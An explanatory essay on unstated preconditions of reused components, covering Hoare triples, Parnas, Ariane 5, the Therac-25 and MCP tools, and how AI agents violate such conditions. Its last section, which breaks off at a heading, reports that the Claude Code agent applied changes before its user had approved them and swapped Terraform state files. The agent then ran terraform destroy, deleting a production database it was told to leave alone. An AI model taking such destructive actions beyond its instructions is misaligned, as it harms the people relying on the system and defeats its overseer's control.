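# Unstated preconditions of reused components and how AI agents fail on them

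## What a precondition is and how it goes unstated

In software engineering, a precondition is something that must be true when a program calls a piece of software for that software to do what its user expects. For example, a square-root function needs a non-negative number, and a command that restores a database from a backup needs a backup to exist. Most programs today use components, which are pieces of software (such as a library, web service, command or test environment) that now serve something other than what their authors first built them for. A component's preconditions still apply when it is reused.

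Some preconditions are documented, and some components check their own, but other preconditions appear nowhere a user will look. An unstated precondition is one that the caller cannot see when making the call, even if it is written down elsewhere. Programmers have faced this problem for more than half a century, and AI agents now face it too. An agent is a program in which a language model decides which actions to take and carries them out by calling components known as tools. The model chooses a tool based on its name, description and schema, a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters and their types. If a precondition is missing from all three, the agent can violate it without any sign that something is wrong.

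### Two calls that are well formed and wrong

Preconditions are usually written as part of a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the command C runs, Q is true when C has finished. P is the component's precondition and Q is its postcondition. Together they form a contract, provided somebody has stated them so that people or programs can check them. The triple comes from *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), in which Tony Hoare set out to prove programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems.

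Hoare's own example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the routine sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as y is no greater than r, it takes y away from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 7 and y = 2 the remainder runs through 7, 5, 3 and 1, the quotient reaches 3, and the routine stops. In today's notation, Hoare proved this:

{true} divide {x = r + y × q and r < y}

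The "true" on the left means that there is no precondition. Yet if y is 0, the routine never stops, because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged and 0 is never greater than r. The proof is still sound because, as Hoare pointed out, the notation makes guarantees only about runs that finish. A caller who wants an answer needs y to be greater than 0, but the triple does not include that condition.

It lacks another one as well. Hoare put that one in a sentence ahead of the program: all the variables are non-negative integers. Divide −7 by 2 and the loop never starts, because 2 is already greater than −7. The routine returns a quotient of 0 and a remainder of −7. The formula on the right even holds, but nobody would accept −7 as a remainder. A triple closer to what a user expects would be:

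{x ≥ 0 and y > 0} divide {x = r + y × q and 0 ≤ r < y}

Both bad calls pass two integers, as the parameter list requires. One hangs, which somebody will notice, but the other returns a wrong answer without raising an error.

An invented command, delete_folder(path), takes a string of text as its only parameter. Its postcondition is that no folder exists at that path and everything else is unchanged. It has several preconditions. The folder at that path must be the one the user means. Nobody may need its contents, unless a copy exists somewhere else. The caller must have the right to delete it, not just the technical ability. And if the path is relative, such as "build", the program must be running in the directory the caller has in mind. If the command runs on "build" from the wrong directory, the argument still has the right type, a folder of that name may well exist, the operating system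 allows the deletion, and the command reports success. The fault is in the state, meaning the facts about files, databases, permissions and earlier actions that a call's effect depends on.

Hoare also gave a rule for running one command after another. If the first command leaves a condition R true, and the second needs R and then makes Q true, running both in order makes Q true. So anyone who feeds the output of one component into another is claiming, knowingly or not, that the first component's postcondition guarantees the second's precondition. Hoare later described the ideal in *Assertions* (2003) as conditions strong enough to express everything that the programmers on either side of an interface need to know. Types and design by contract put parts of that ideal into code, but most interfaces fall well short of it.

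### Connections as assumptions

Diagrams of a software system usually show the connections between modules as calls, parameters and shared data. The software engineer David Parnas called this "a highly dangerous oversimplification" in a 1971 conference paper, and repeated the argument a few years later in *Software Engineering or Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*. For Parnas, the connections are the assumptions that modules make about each other. An assumption here is any fact about one module that another module's code relies on, whether or not that fact appears in a call. In a later lecture, *Modularization by Information Hiding*, Parnas described "almost invisible connections" between modules that people thought were independent.

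Parnas also had some evidence that writing the assumptions down works. In the fall of 1971, students in a class each worked alone to build a module for a small indexing program from a precise specification. Fifteen of the twenty students produced a module that met its specification. Those modules could be combined in 192 ways, and all 25 combinations that the testers tried ran successfully, although no student had known which modules would be used together. Parnas conceded, however, that any new method works well when enthusiastic researchers apply it to a small problem.

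A larger attempt at reuse, with parts that nobody had specified in this way, went badly. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) described how their group at Carnegie Mellon University built Aesop, a system that generates design environments for software architects. They planned to assemble most of its infrastructure from four existing parts: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for broadcasting events between programs, and a generator for remote procedure calls. All four were written in C or C++ and had been used in many earlier projects, and their source code was available. The team estimated that the work would take six months and one person-year. It took two years and nearly five person-years, and at first the prototype needed several minutes to save a diagram of about 20 objects.

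The worst trouble was over which part controlled execution. Three of the four parts contained an event loop, the code that waits for the next event and decides what runs in response, and no two were compatible. The team had to reverse-engineer one loop so that it would also poll for another's events, and ran out of time to adapt the third. The database's designers had treated any simultaneous work by two tools as a conflict and blocked it, but Aesop's tools had to cooperate by handing work to each other, so the team wrote its own transaction manager on top of the database.

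Garlan and colleagues called this architectural mismatch. Reusable parts make conflicting assumptions about the system around them, and those assumptions are almost always implicit. The team considered whether they were just poor system builders, and one team's account of why its own project overran is limited evidence. But their explanation of why the documentation did not help is persuasive. Good documentation might list the preconditions for calling a routine, but engineers had no convention or vocabulary for recording a fact such as "this part expects to control the main loop". Fourteen years later, in *Architectural Mismatch: Why Reuse Is Still So Hard*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) still judged everyday architectural documentation "impoverished at best".

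### Four ways to go unstated

A precondition can escape the caller in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

1. Nobody ever knew it. The component's authors never met a situation in which the condition was false, so they had no occasion to think of it. Someone who writes an event loop for programs that have only one may never ask what happens when there are two.

2. It held by accident in the first use. A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing very large data sets, gave an example in a comment on Colyer's *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a summary of Parnas's 1971 paper. Java's specification does not require an output stream to be safe when several threads write to it at once. Hadoop's stream happened to be safe, and HBase, a database that runs on top of it, came to depend on that. Then Hadoop shipped an encrypted stream that handled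 simultaneous writes differently, and HBase broke. The developers learn of such expectations, the comment explains, when a new release breaks something.

3. It is on record where the caller does not look. The condition may stand in a manual, a comment in the source code or a page meant for administrators, while the caller works from a one-line summary.

4. People wrote it and read it, and nobody checked it. This stretches the word "unstated", since the caller may have seen the condition. What the caller cannot see at the point of the call is whether it holds. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, applied the Hoare triple to 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model. Of the constraints that belonged to the request itself, 67% were only requests to the model, with no code to verify them.

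Better documentation helps most when a condition is recorded in the wrong place. If people have read a condition but never tested it, the remedy is a runtime check, which is code that tests the condition on each call and rejects the call if the condition doesn't hold. A condition that nobody knew about, or that held by luck, is harder to handle because somebody first has to discover it, usually by asking what has changed since the component last worked. Reading the code may not reveal it because, as Weng and colleagues observe, a missing check leaves no trace there.

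Preconditions also differ in what they are about.

| Subject of the condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Values and units | The temperature must be in Celsius, though any number passes |
| Order and state | The shopping basket must exist, and must not have expired, before an item goes in |
| Authority | The user must want this deletion; a password that permits it is not enough |
| Surroundings | The command must run in the right directory, on the right network or on the right kind of machine |
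| A safeguard in another layer | Code that executes whatever a model writes needs a sandbox around it |

Hoare warned in 1969 that many large programs "inadvertently" depend on some property of one machine. For example, if a computer's largest integer is 3, adding 1 to 3 might stop the program, give 3 again or wrap round to 0. A program that is correct under one of these rules can fail under another. Hoare wanted any such dependence listed among the program's preconditions.

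Safeguards in another layer are easy to miss because the component can look complete without them. Weng and colleagues found a case in the coding agent Codewhale, which runs a model's reply as Python code whenever the reply contains a certain marker. There is no approval step and no sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the code can reach), although Codewhale's documentation uses the word "sandboxed". The program checks only whether the reply contains code.

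### What an agent receives when it calls a tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which programs called servers offer tools to agents. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates a tool call with a weather service. The agent's client program first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns a definition with the name get_weather, the description "Get current weather information for a location", and a schema with one required parameter, a string called location, which should be a city name or zip code. The client puts this definition and the user's question into the model's context, the input the model works from. The model picks the tool and writes the argument "New York". The client sends the call, and the server runs it and returns 72°F, partly cloudy, and a flag showing no error. The model reads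 the result and either answers the user or makes another call.

A definition can also carry a display title, icons, a schema for the output and optional annotations about the tool's behavior, which clients must distrust unless they trust the server. It has no field for preconditions, so an author who thinks of them has to put them in the description or, if they concern the arguments, in the schema. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026), tool schemas can now use every keyword of the current JSON Schema standard. An author can therefore write complex rules, such as a range for a number or a second argument that must accompany the first, but still has no keyword for stating that a folder is disposable.

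Two weather tools in the specification's examples use different units. The first reports Fahrenheit in its text. The second returns a temperature whose type is "number", and only the human-readable note beside it mentions Celsius. If an agent passed the first tool's 72 to a component built for the second tool's output, the value would satisfy the type but be treated as Celsius.

The specification uses a shopping basket as an example of preconditions on order and state. One tool creates the basket and returns an identifier, and another adds items to the basket with that identifier. The protocol treats the identifier as an ordinary string, and nothing in it shows whether the basket still exists. The specification advises server authors to state the expiry rule in the description of the tool that creates the basket, where the model can see it, and to return an error that explains the problem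 if a call comes too late. Another example is a travel tool that refuses a departure date in the past and includes the current date in its error message so that the model can correct itself. Runtime checks like these reveal an unstated precondition at the first failure, but they exist only for conditions that somebody foresaw.

### How an agent differs from a programmer

The Aesop team had source code, skilled colleagues and, in the end, two years. An agent may have only its context and what the model retained from training, which is likely to include little about a company's private tools. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of what such descriptions leave out, gives the example of a finance assistant. The description of its stock-price tool offered a choice between a period and "start and end", but never defined start and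 end as parameters or gave a date format. When asked about a single month, the model requested several years of prices. Nothing failed, but the answers became slow and expensive until the assistant's team switched to a version of the tool that named both dates and their format.

Agents also join components that nobody planned to join. In 1995, mismatch was a problem that developers faced before a system was in use. By 2009, Garlan and colleagues were worried about systems that rearrange themselves while running, where mismatch is much harder to avoid and repair. Agents routinely rearrange systems in this way, and can pass one server's output to another server whose developers have never heard of the first. Tool names can also clash, because in MCP they are meant to be unique only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search".

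A programmer who misunderstands a deletion command has some time to find out while writing and testing the script, but an agent can choose the command and run it within seconds. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. In the systems that Weng and colleagues studied, 48% of the model outputs could steer what the program did next or be executed themselves, and 73% of those never reached a person.

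In some respects an agent is better placed than a programmer to find preconditions. It can read a tool's whole manual before a call, which few people do, and reread it before the hundredth call. It can list a folder's contents before deleting the folder. Given the source code, it might have found Aesop's three event loops in an afternoon. These abilities should help a good deal with preconditions that are recorded somewhere obscure, if the agent can access the record and something prompts it to look.

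Parnas's work suggests a limit to the benefit. He argued in 1971 that good programmers use whatever information they have, including facts that nobody meant them to rely on, so a designer should give them a precise account of the interface and withhold the rest. In 2016, Colyer wondered whether Parnas would still call it harmful to share source code outside the team that works on it, and Parnas replied that he would. According to the Hadoop developer's comment, file listings there come out sorted, though nobody decided that they should. An agent that discovers this by reading the code closely has learned a fact about the current version, and may then write a program that depends on that fact staying true.

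## Ariane 5 and Therac-25: software reused after its surroundings changed

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. Its guidance units ran software that came almost unchanged from Ariane 4 and depended on a fact about Ariane 4's flight path that was not true of Ariane 5's. About ten years earlier, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Some of its software came from older machines, where separate safety circuits had made at least one of the software's faults harmless.

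### How Ariane 5 lost its guidance

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. Each used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The active unit sent its measurements to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swiveling the engine nozzles. The other unit ran alongside as a backup.

Before launch, such a unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north, a process called alignment. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known position, so its results mean nothing after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it still ran for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, near the end of the countdown. Engineers had asked for this more than ten years before the Ariane 5 launch so that they could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment. Repeating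 it took 45 minutes or more and could make them miss the launch window. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's official investigation report, describes what happened next. Times count from the command to ignite the main engine, about 7 seconds before lift-off.

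1. The rocket lifted off normally and gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment code was still running. One of the values it calculated, as an indicator of its own precision, was the "horizontal bias", which is related to horizontal speed.
2. At 36.7 seconds, the backup unit tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The largest such integer is 32,767, and the value was greater than that. The conversion raised an exception, an error that stops normal execution unless the program handles it. This program had no handler for it.
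3. Under its specification, a unit had to report any exception, store a record of it and shut down its processor. The backup did so.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way. The main computer could not switch to the backup because the backup was already dead.
5. The active unit transmitted a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
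6. At about 39 seconds, the rocket was flying at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. The boosters broke away, and their separation triggered the self-destruct system.

Searchers recovered both units near the launch pad, and investigators read their memories. When the investigators ran the unit's software in a simulation with the flight's real trajectory, it failed in the same way. The evidence leaves little doubt about this sequence, and the later arguments were all about why nobody had prevented it.

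### What the conversion required and where that was written

The conversion had a simple precondition:

−32,768 ≤ horizontal bias ≤ 32,767

In practice this limited how fast the rocket could travel horizontally while the alignment code was running. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the value within the limit, with a margin, throughout the first 40 seconds of flight.

The developers knew that conversions like this one could fail. They had analyzed every operation that might raise an exception, found seven variables at risk, and protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because the unit's computer was supposed to use no more than 80% of its capacity, and because they reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning, even for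 Ariane 4.

The project partners had agreed on the decision at several contractual levels. But the Board found no direct reference to its justification in the source code, and the volume of documents had "essentially obscured" the decision from outside reviewers. By joint agreement, the unit's specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so a reader could not learn from it how fast the new rocket would go. It also did not list the limits on use that followed from the way the supplier had built the unit, such as the maximum speed it could handle.

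The shutdown rule also had a precondition. Ariane's engineers had designed it for random hardware failures, which would be very unlikely to strike both units at once, so it made sense to turn off the broken unit and use the other. But a design error in software is present in every copy, and here the rule shut down two healthy units. The Board wrote that this decision "finally proved fatal". The main computer, in turn, worked correctly only if the numbers it received were measurements, and it had no effective way to distinguish them from diagnostics.

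The project also had two good chances to find the problem by testing. The supplier tested the units for environmental conditions beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never ran them through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. It could have done so on the ground with a turntable and simulated accelerometer signals, and the Board concluded that this would have exposed the failure. Later, engineers simulated many complete flights, using software models in place of the two real units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the simulated signals would have been too imprecise and partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The Board accepted the technical arguments but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as proof that the units would work on Ariane 5.

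### The dispute over contracts

In *Design by Contract*, published half a year after the Board reported, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) drew a lesson from the accident: "Reuse without a contract is sheer folly!" Jean-Marc Jézéquel was a computer scientist at the French research institute IRISA, and Bertrand Meyer headed a company that sold Eiffel, a programming language in which programmers write preconditions and postconditions into the code.

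Jézéquel and Meyer considered bad management, the programming language, the original analysis and inadequate testing, and rejected each as the main explanation. They blamed the lack of a precise specification attached to a reusable module. They proposed that the conversion routine should have begun with a line requiring horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias. They argued that this would "probably" have prevented the crash, mostly because Eiffel's tools copy such conditions into the documentation, and any competent quality team would then have checked that every call met them. Testers could also have turned the condition on as a runtime check, though Jézéquel and Meyer conceded that it would probably have been off during the flight to limit the computer's workload.

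Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, answered from experience with safety-critical software and doubted every step needed for documentation to have saved the rocket. The developers would have had to document the condition, even though they thought a violation improbable, and to document it correctly. Reviewers with the right expertise would then have had to read the code, pick this condition out of a great many others, and know enough about Ariane 5 to see that the rocket would violate it.

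The proposed line was itself wrong, which supports the doubt about writing it correctly. It took an integer as its input, but the exception occurred while the unit was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the program would have failed before reaching the check. It also had no lower bound, so it would have accepted −40,000, which does not fit in 16 bits either. *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997), a web version of the same article, also described the 16-bit integer as unsigned and gave the limit as 2¹⁶, twice the correct figure. Two experts who knew which bug they were looking for got the precondition wrong, though they were writing a two-page magazine column, and a real project would have had time to correct the mistakes.

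Garlington's more serious objection was that the supplier did not have the Ariane 5 trajectory, so its reviewers could not have worked out whether horizontal bias would stay within the bound. Checking the condition during tests would not have helped either, because Ariane 4 data would never have violated it. The company responsible for the whole rocket had the trajectory, but it had helped decide to leave that data out of the unit's specification and had chosen not to test the real units in its simulations.

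Eachus (1997), a software engineer writing in a newsgroup thread about the article, went further and said that the condition had existed all along. By this account, there were pages of documentation on the conversion and volumes on running the alignment code after lift-off, but nobody had the job of comparing the Ariane 4 software's specification with Ariane 5's. Eachus guessed that one engineer given that job would have found the problem. The post's main point fits the Board's findings well, but its details need some caution because it cites no documents for most of this and gives the number of protected variables as five, where the Board counted four.

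Eachus also pointed out that the software treated the out-of-range number as a sign of broken hardware, handed over to the other unit and sent out diagnostics. This gives reason to doubt that a runtime check in flight would have saved the rocket. A violated precondition in Eiffel raises an exception, and on Ariane 5 any exception shut the unit down. The check would also have needed a safe response, such as continuing to send the best available estimate of the rocket's orientation. The Board recommended this for all sensors. It also recommended a simpler fix for the alignment code, switching it off at lift-off.

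Defending the original article, which he had co-written, Meyer (1997) wrote in the newsgroup on August 11 that design by contract was "a necessary condition to avoid more Ariane-like failures". Robert Dewar, a prominent advocate of the rival language Ada, replied that the argument showed at best that contracts might have been sufficient. Four days after the first post, Meyer said that the article had never presented contracts as the only method that could have found the flaw, and that such a claim "would be silly". The article's point was that reuse without a contract is folly and had directly caused the failure.

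Jézéquel conceded more, writing on a web page that collected the debate that contracts were strictly neither sufficient nor necessary. The necessary step, Jézéquel wrote, was to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. Jézéquel added that contracts are part of the specification even though they are written in the code, and that tools can extract them for whoever does the checking. Garlington took this as agreement with the critique of the article, and that reading seems fair.

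Apart from the question of Eiffel, the two sides largely agreed that a component's limits should be recorded where the next user will find them. The Board wanted to make it mandatory to declare such limits for every mission-critical device, and believed that a declaration would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Ladkin (1998), a professor at the University of Bielefeld who reviewed the dispute, judged the failure to be an error in requirements and found the reasoning of Jézéquel and Meyer "fundamentally mistaken". Yet Ladkin came close to their conclusion, reasoning that documenting assumptions about the range of data is good practice and that a language requiring programmers to write "no handler" explicitly would have shown safety inspectors that the handler was missing.

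But a written limit would have helped only if someone had compared it with the new trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out. A clear statement of the limit might have led somebody to ask for the trajectory, but nobody can know. There is much stronger evidence that a realistic test would have exposed the failure, since the Board ran one after the accident and the software failed as it had in flight.

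### The Therac-25 and the interlocks it lacked

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumors with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays made from that beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each type of treatment. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the machine, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits, letters and government files, without direct access to AECL's software development records. AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-6, which produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20, which also produced electrons. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience. Their hardware could work without the computer and kept its interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from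 operating in an unsafe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all of those interlocks, relying more on software for safety.

Much of that software came from older machines. A single programmer developed it over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and apparently wrote very little documentation. AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20 for electron treatments. The company's quality assurance manager seems not to have known about this reuse, which was discovered only after a Therac-25 fault was also found in the Therac-20.

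That fault appeared when an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly. Suppose the operator typed "x" for X-ray where the prescription called for "e", for electron, and then moved the cursor down to the command line:

1. The program took the prescription to be complete and loaded the settings for X-rays.
2. It began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about 8 seconds. It was supposed to watch for corrections during that time, but because of a mistake in the code it stopped watching after the first of several short delays.
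3. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the 8 seconds were over. The screen showed the correction.
4. A separate part of the program read the new value and turned the turntable to the position for electrons. The other settings were still those for X-rays.
5. Nothing in the software compared the two. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

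### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are later estimates, and their exact values are uncertain because clinics that simulated the faults got widely varying results.

| Date and place | Estimated dose | Harm to the patient | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 rads, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm | Never established |
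| July 26, 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | AECL suspected a switch; probably software |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer needing surgery; minor disability | Never established |
| March 21, 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second | Paralysis; died of complications five months later | Fast editing |
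| April 11, 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 rads when AECL reproduced the fault | Brain injury; died three weeks later | Fast editing |
| January 17, 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer | Counter overflow |

After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error. They had to practice typing fast enough to trigger it. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them that speed mattered.

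Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then wondered whether a Therac-20 could do the same. His center used one to train students. Ever since the center acquired it, the machine had blown fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then worked normally for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of corrections coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced the problem to the same bug.

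Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20, where independent circuits monitored the scanning that spreads the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on when the settings were wrong. The comparison closely resembles a controlled experiment, since both machines had the same fault and only the Therac-20 had the protective circuits. But it applies directly only to the two Tyler overdoses, because investigators never established which errors caused the first three accidents, and the 1987 accident involved a different error.

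The Yakima accident involved a variable that controlled whether the program checked the turntable's position. The program did the check only if the variable was not 0. It added 1 to the variable on every pass through its setup routine, hundreds of times per treatment, but the variable occupied a single byte and could not go above 255. On every 256th pass the variable returned to 0, and the program skipped the check. The operator in Yakima pressed "set" at just that moment, while the turntable was still in a position meant for lining up the patient with a light. AECL fixed the error by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1 on each pass.

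### What the Therac software required and who could have checked

The borrowed software was safe only if something outside it stopped the beam whenever its settings were inconsistent. There is no sign that anyone had written this down, or that the original programmers knew it. On the Therac-20, the circuits stopped the beam, so the software's fault showed up only as a maintenance problem. The long record without injuries was evidence about the whole machine, but people could understandably have credited it to the software. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that software is safe because it has been used a lot, since safety depends on the system around it.

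AECL had its best chance to notice that the software depended on hardware interlocks when it was deciding which ones to leave out. It excluded software errors from its March 1983 safety analysis on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification for the figure.

After the Hamilton accident, the clinic's consultant recommended the missing safeguard, a device independent of the computer to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation authority asked AECL for one in November 1985, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL did not install it. It had blamed a faulty switch, improved the switch's design and told hospitals that safety had increased by at least five orders of magnitude. The people asking for the device could see the need for it without knowing about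 the editing fault, because only software protected patients if the turntable was in the wrong position.

The operators could do little with the information the machine gave them. In the first Tyler accident, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed a dose of 6 units, although the operator had requested 202. The machine's dose sensors worked only up to a certain intensity of radiation, and the concentrated beam saturated them, so they indicated far too low a dose. The dose check therefore also had an unstated precondition, and it failed exactly when the overdose was large. The operator, who was used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

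AECL's first remedy after Tyler was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. The letter gave users a new precondition, "do not use this key", but no reason to take it seriously. After the second Yakima accident, in 1987, the FDA concluded that software alone could not assure the machine's safety. The final repairs included a hardware circuit that cuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation and an independent sensor on the turntable. Leveson and Turner note that such a circuit protects against a wide range of faults, including ones nobody has found. An AECL manager told the FDA that changes already planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented the 1987 accident.

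### A bound on a value and a safeguard in another layer

The Ariane condition limited the value of one number at one line of code. An engineer could write it as an inequality, calculate whether the new rocket would satisfy it, and test the answer on the ground. The hard part was making sure that the same person knew both the limit and the new rocket's trajectory.

The Therac condition is harder to write as a contract. A programmer could have required the beam settings to match the turntable's position, and that check would probably have stopped the Tyler overdoses. But it would have run inside the same program, among routines that shared memory without proper coordination. The Yakima accident happened despite a software check, because an error in the program skipped it. In the Therac-20, the software had depended on protection that kept working when the software was wrong, which a check inside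 the software cannot provide.

Ariane 5 also had a safeguard in another layer, a backup unit, but it failed because it shared the fault it was supposed to protect against. A second unit with different software might have survived, and so might an identical one that kept sending its best estimates. A list of safeguards is therefore of little use in judging a system until someone has checked which failures would defeat several of them at once.

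The two conditions also call for different checks when someone reuses a component. If the component depends on a bound on a value, they need to check whether the new inputs go beyond the old ones. If it depends on a safeguard elsewhere, they need to find out which errors the old system was catching. AECL might have learned this from the Therac-20's maintenance history if anyone had collected it, because each time a fuse blew in Chicago, the hardware had stopped the software from doing something dangerous. The center treated the blown fuses as a fault in the machine until Borger investigated.

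## A Terraform command run against the wrong record of what existed

On the night of February 26, 2026, the coding agent Claude Code deleted the database and servers behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data and machine learning engineering. It used Terraform, HashiCorp's program for creating, changing and deleting cloud resources such as servers, networks and databases. Terraform worked as documented, but it used a different record of existing resources from the one the platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, expected.

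### How Terraform keeps track of resources

A Terraform user writes a configuration, a set of text files describing the resources that should exist. Terraform keeps a separate state file, which links each entry to a real object. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the configuration describes a server named "foo", and the state file records that "foo" has the ID i-abcd1234. Early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and relied on tags attached to the resources, but some resources and cloud providers do not support tags.

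Most work with Terraform uses three commands:

- plan compares the configuration with the real objects that Terraform manages and lists the changes needed to make them match. It is a dry run, meaning that it reports what would happen without doing it.
- apply carries out the changes.
- destroy deletes every object that Terraform manages under that configuration.

Before planning, Terraform queries the cloud provider for the current condition of each object in the state file. It does not search the account for objects missing from the file. If the file is empty, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration, even if all of it already exists.

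Terraform's provisioning commands act on the user's current folder and workspace, as HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* explains. By default, Terraform keeps its state in a file in that folder. HashiCorp's *State* warns that users can lose a local file and recommends storing the state remotely.

A user can type "terraform destroy" without naming anything to delete, because the state file supplies the list. The command's precondition is therefore about that file:

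{the state file lists only objects the user means to remove} destroy {none of those objects exists}

Terraform cannot test this condition, because it can confirm that each listed object exists but not that anyone wants it destroyed. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* says that users will typically not want to destroy long-lived objects in production (the live system that customers use), and recommends the command for removing temporary ones. That advice is on a web page and the list of objects is in a file, so neither is visible in the command itself. Destroy normally shows the user its plan and waits for approval, but the option -auto-approve skips that step, according to the copy of the command's reference on Mintlify.

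### Seven decisions

Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how he was moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon Web Services (AWS). He added some details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Together they give this sequence:

1. Grigorev put the new site into the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, so that the two could share a private network. Claude Code advised him to keep them separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
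2. Grigorev let the agent run commands without asking permission. He was on a new computer and assumed that the state file was in remote storage, but it was still on his old one.
3. The agent ran plan. Without the state file, Terraform proposed to create about a hundred resources, where Grigorev expected five or six. The agent went on to apply while he was still taking this in. He stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
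4. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him the list first. The agent began deleting them through AWS's command-line interface.
5. Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer as an archive, with the real state file inside, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He thought that the cleanup was finished.
6. The agent unpacked the archive, replacing the current state file with the older one. Grigorev did not notice.
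7. The agent ran into trouble with the remaining deletions and announced that it would use terraform destroy, because Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this made sense and did not stop it.

The two accounts agree on the most important steps but differ on small points, such as who first suggested deleting the duplicates through AWS.

The agent's argument for running `destroy` would have been sound before it swapped the state files. The state file from that evening listed what the interrupted `apply` had created, so `destroy` would have removed only the duplicates. After the swap, the same command targeted the course platform.

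Grigorev blames himself, not Claude, and he did make most of the early decisions. But the agent made the swap and proposed the command, and it was better placed than he was to see the conflict. On Ariane 5, nobody had the job of comparing the software's limit with the new trajectory. Here, in one session, the agent was told to leave production alone, unpacked a file listing production, and ran a command that deletes whatever that file lists. It apparently never compared the three. Grigorev's instruction to see a list first was also a precondition, and it depended entirely on the agent's compliance.

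### What the command deleted

The course platform went offline. Its database, private network, server cluster and load balancers were gone, as were two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. One table had held 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev stayed calm at first because AWS made a snapshot, a copy of the database, every night at 2 AM, but then he found that the snapshots were gone too. He could have used them to restore a damaged database, but they did not protect him against its deletion. He told Rootly that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups, which he had not known. In his own post, he adds that AWS support found the request was to delete everything. This suggests that a different request might have kept the snapshots.

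Around midnight, Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support staff replied within 40 minutes. They found a snapshot that did not appear in his console; AWS had in effect delayed the final deletion without his knowledge. Restoring the snapshot took until about 10 PM the next day. Meanwhile, he rebuilt much of the rest fairly quickly from his Terraform configuration, which could not recreate the data.

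### Which safeguards would have worked

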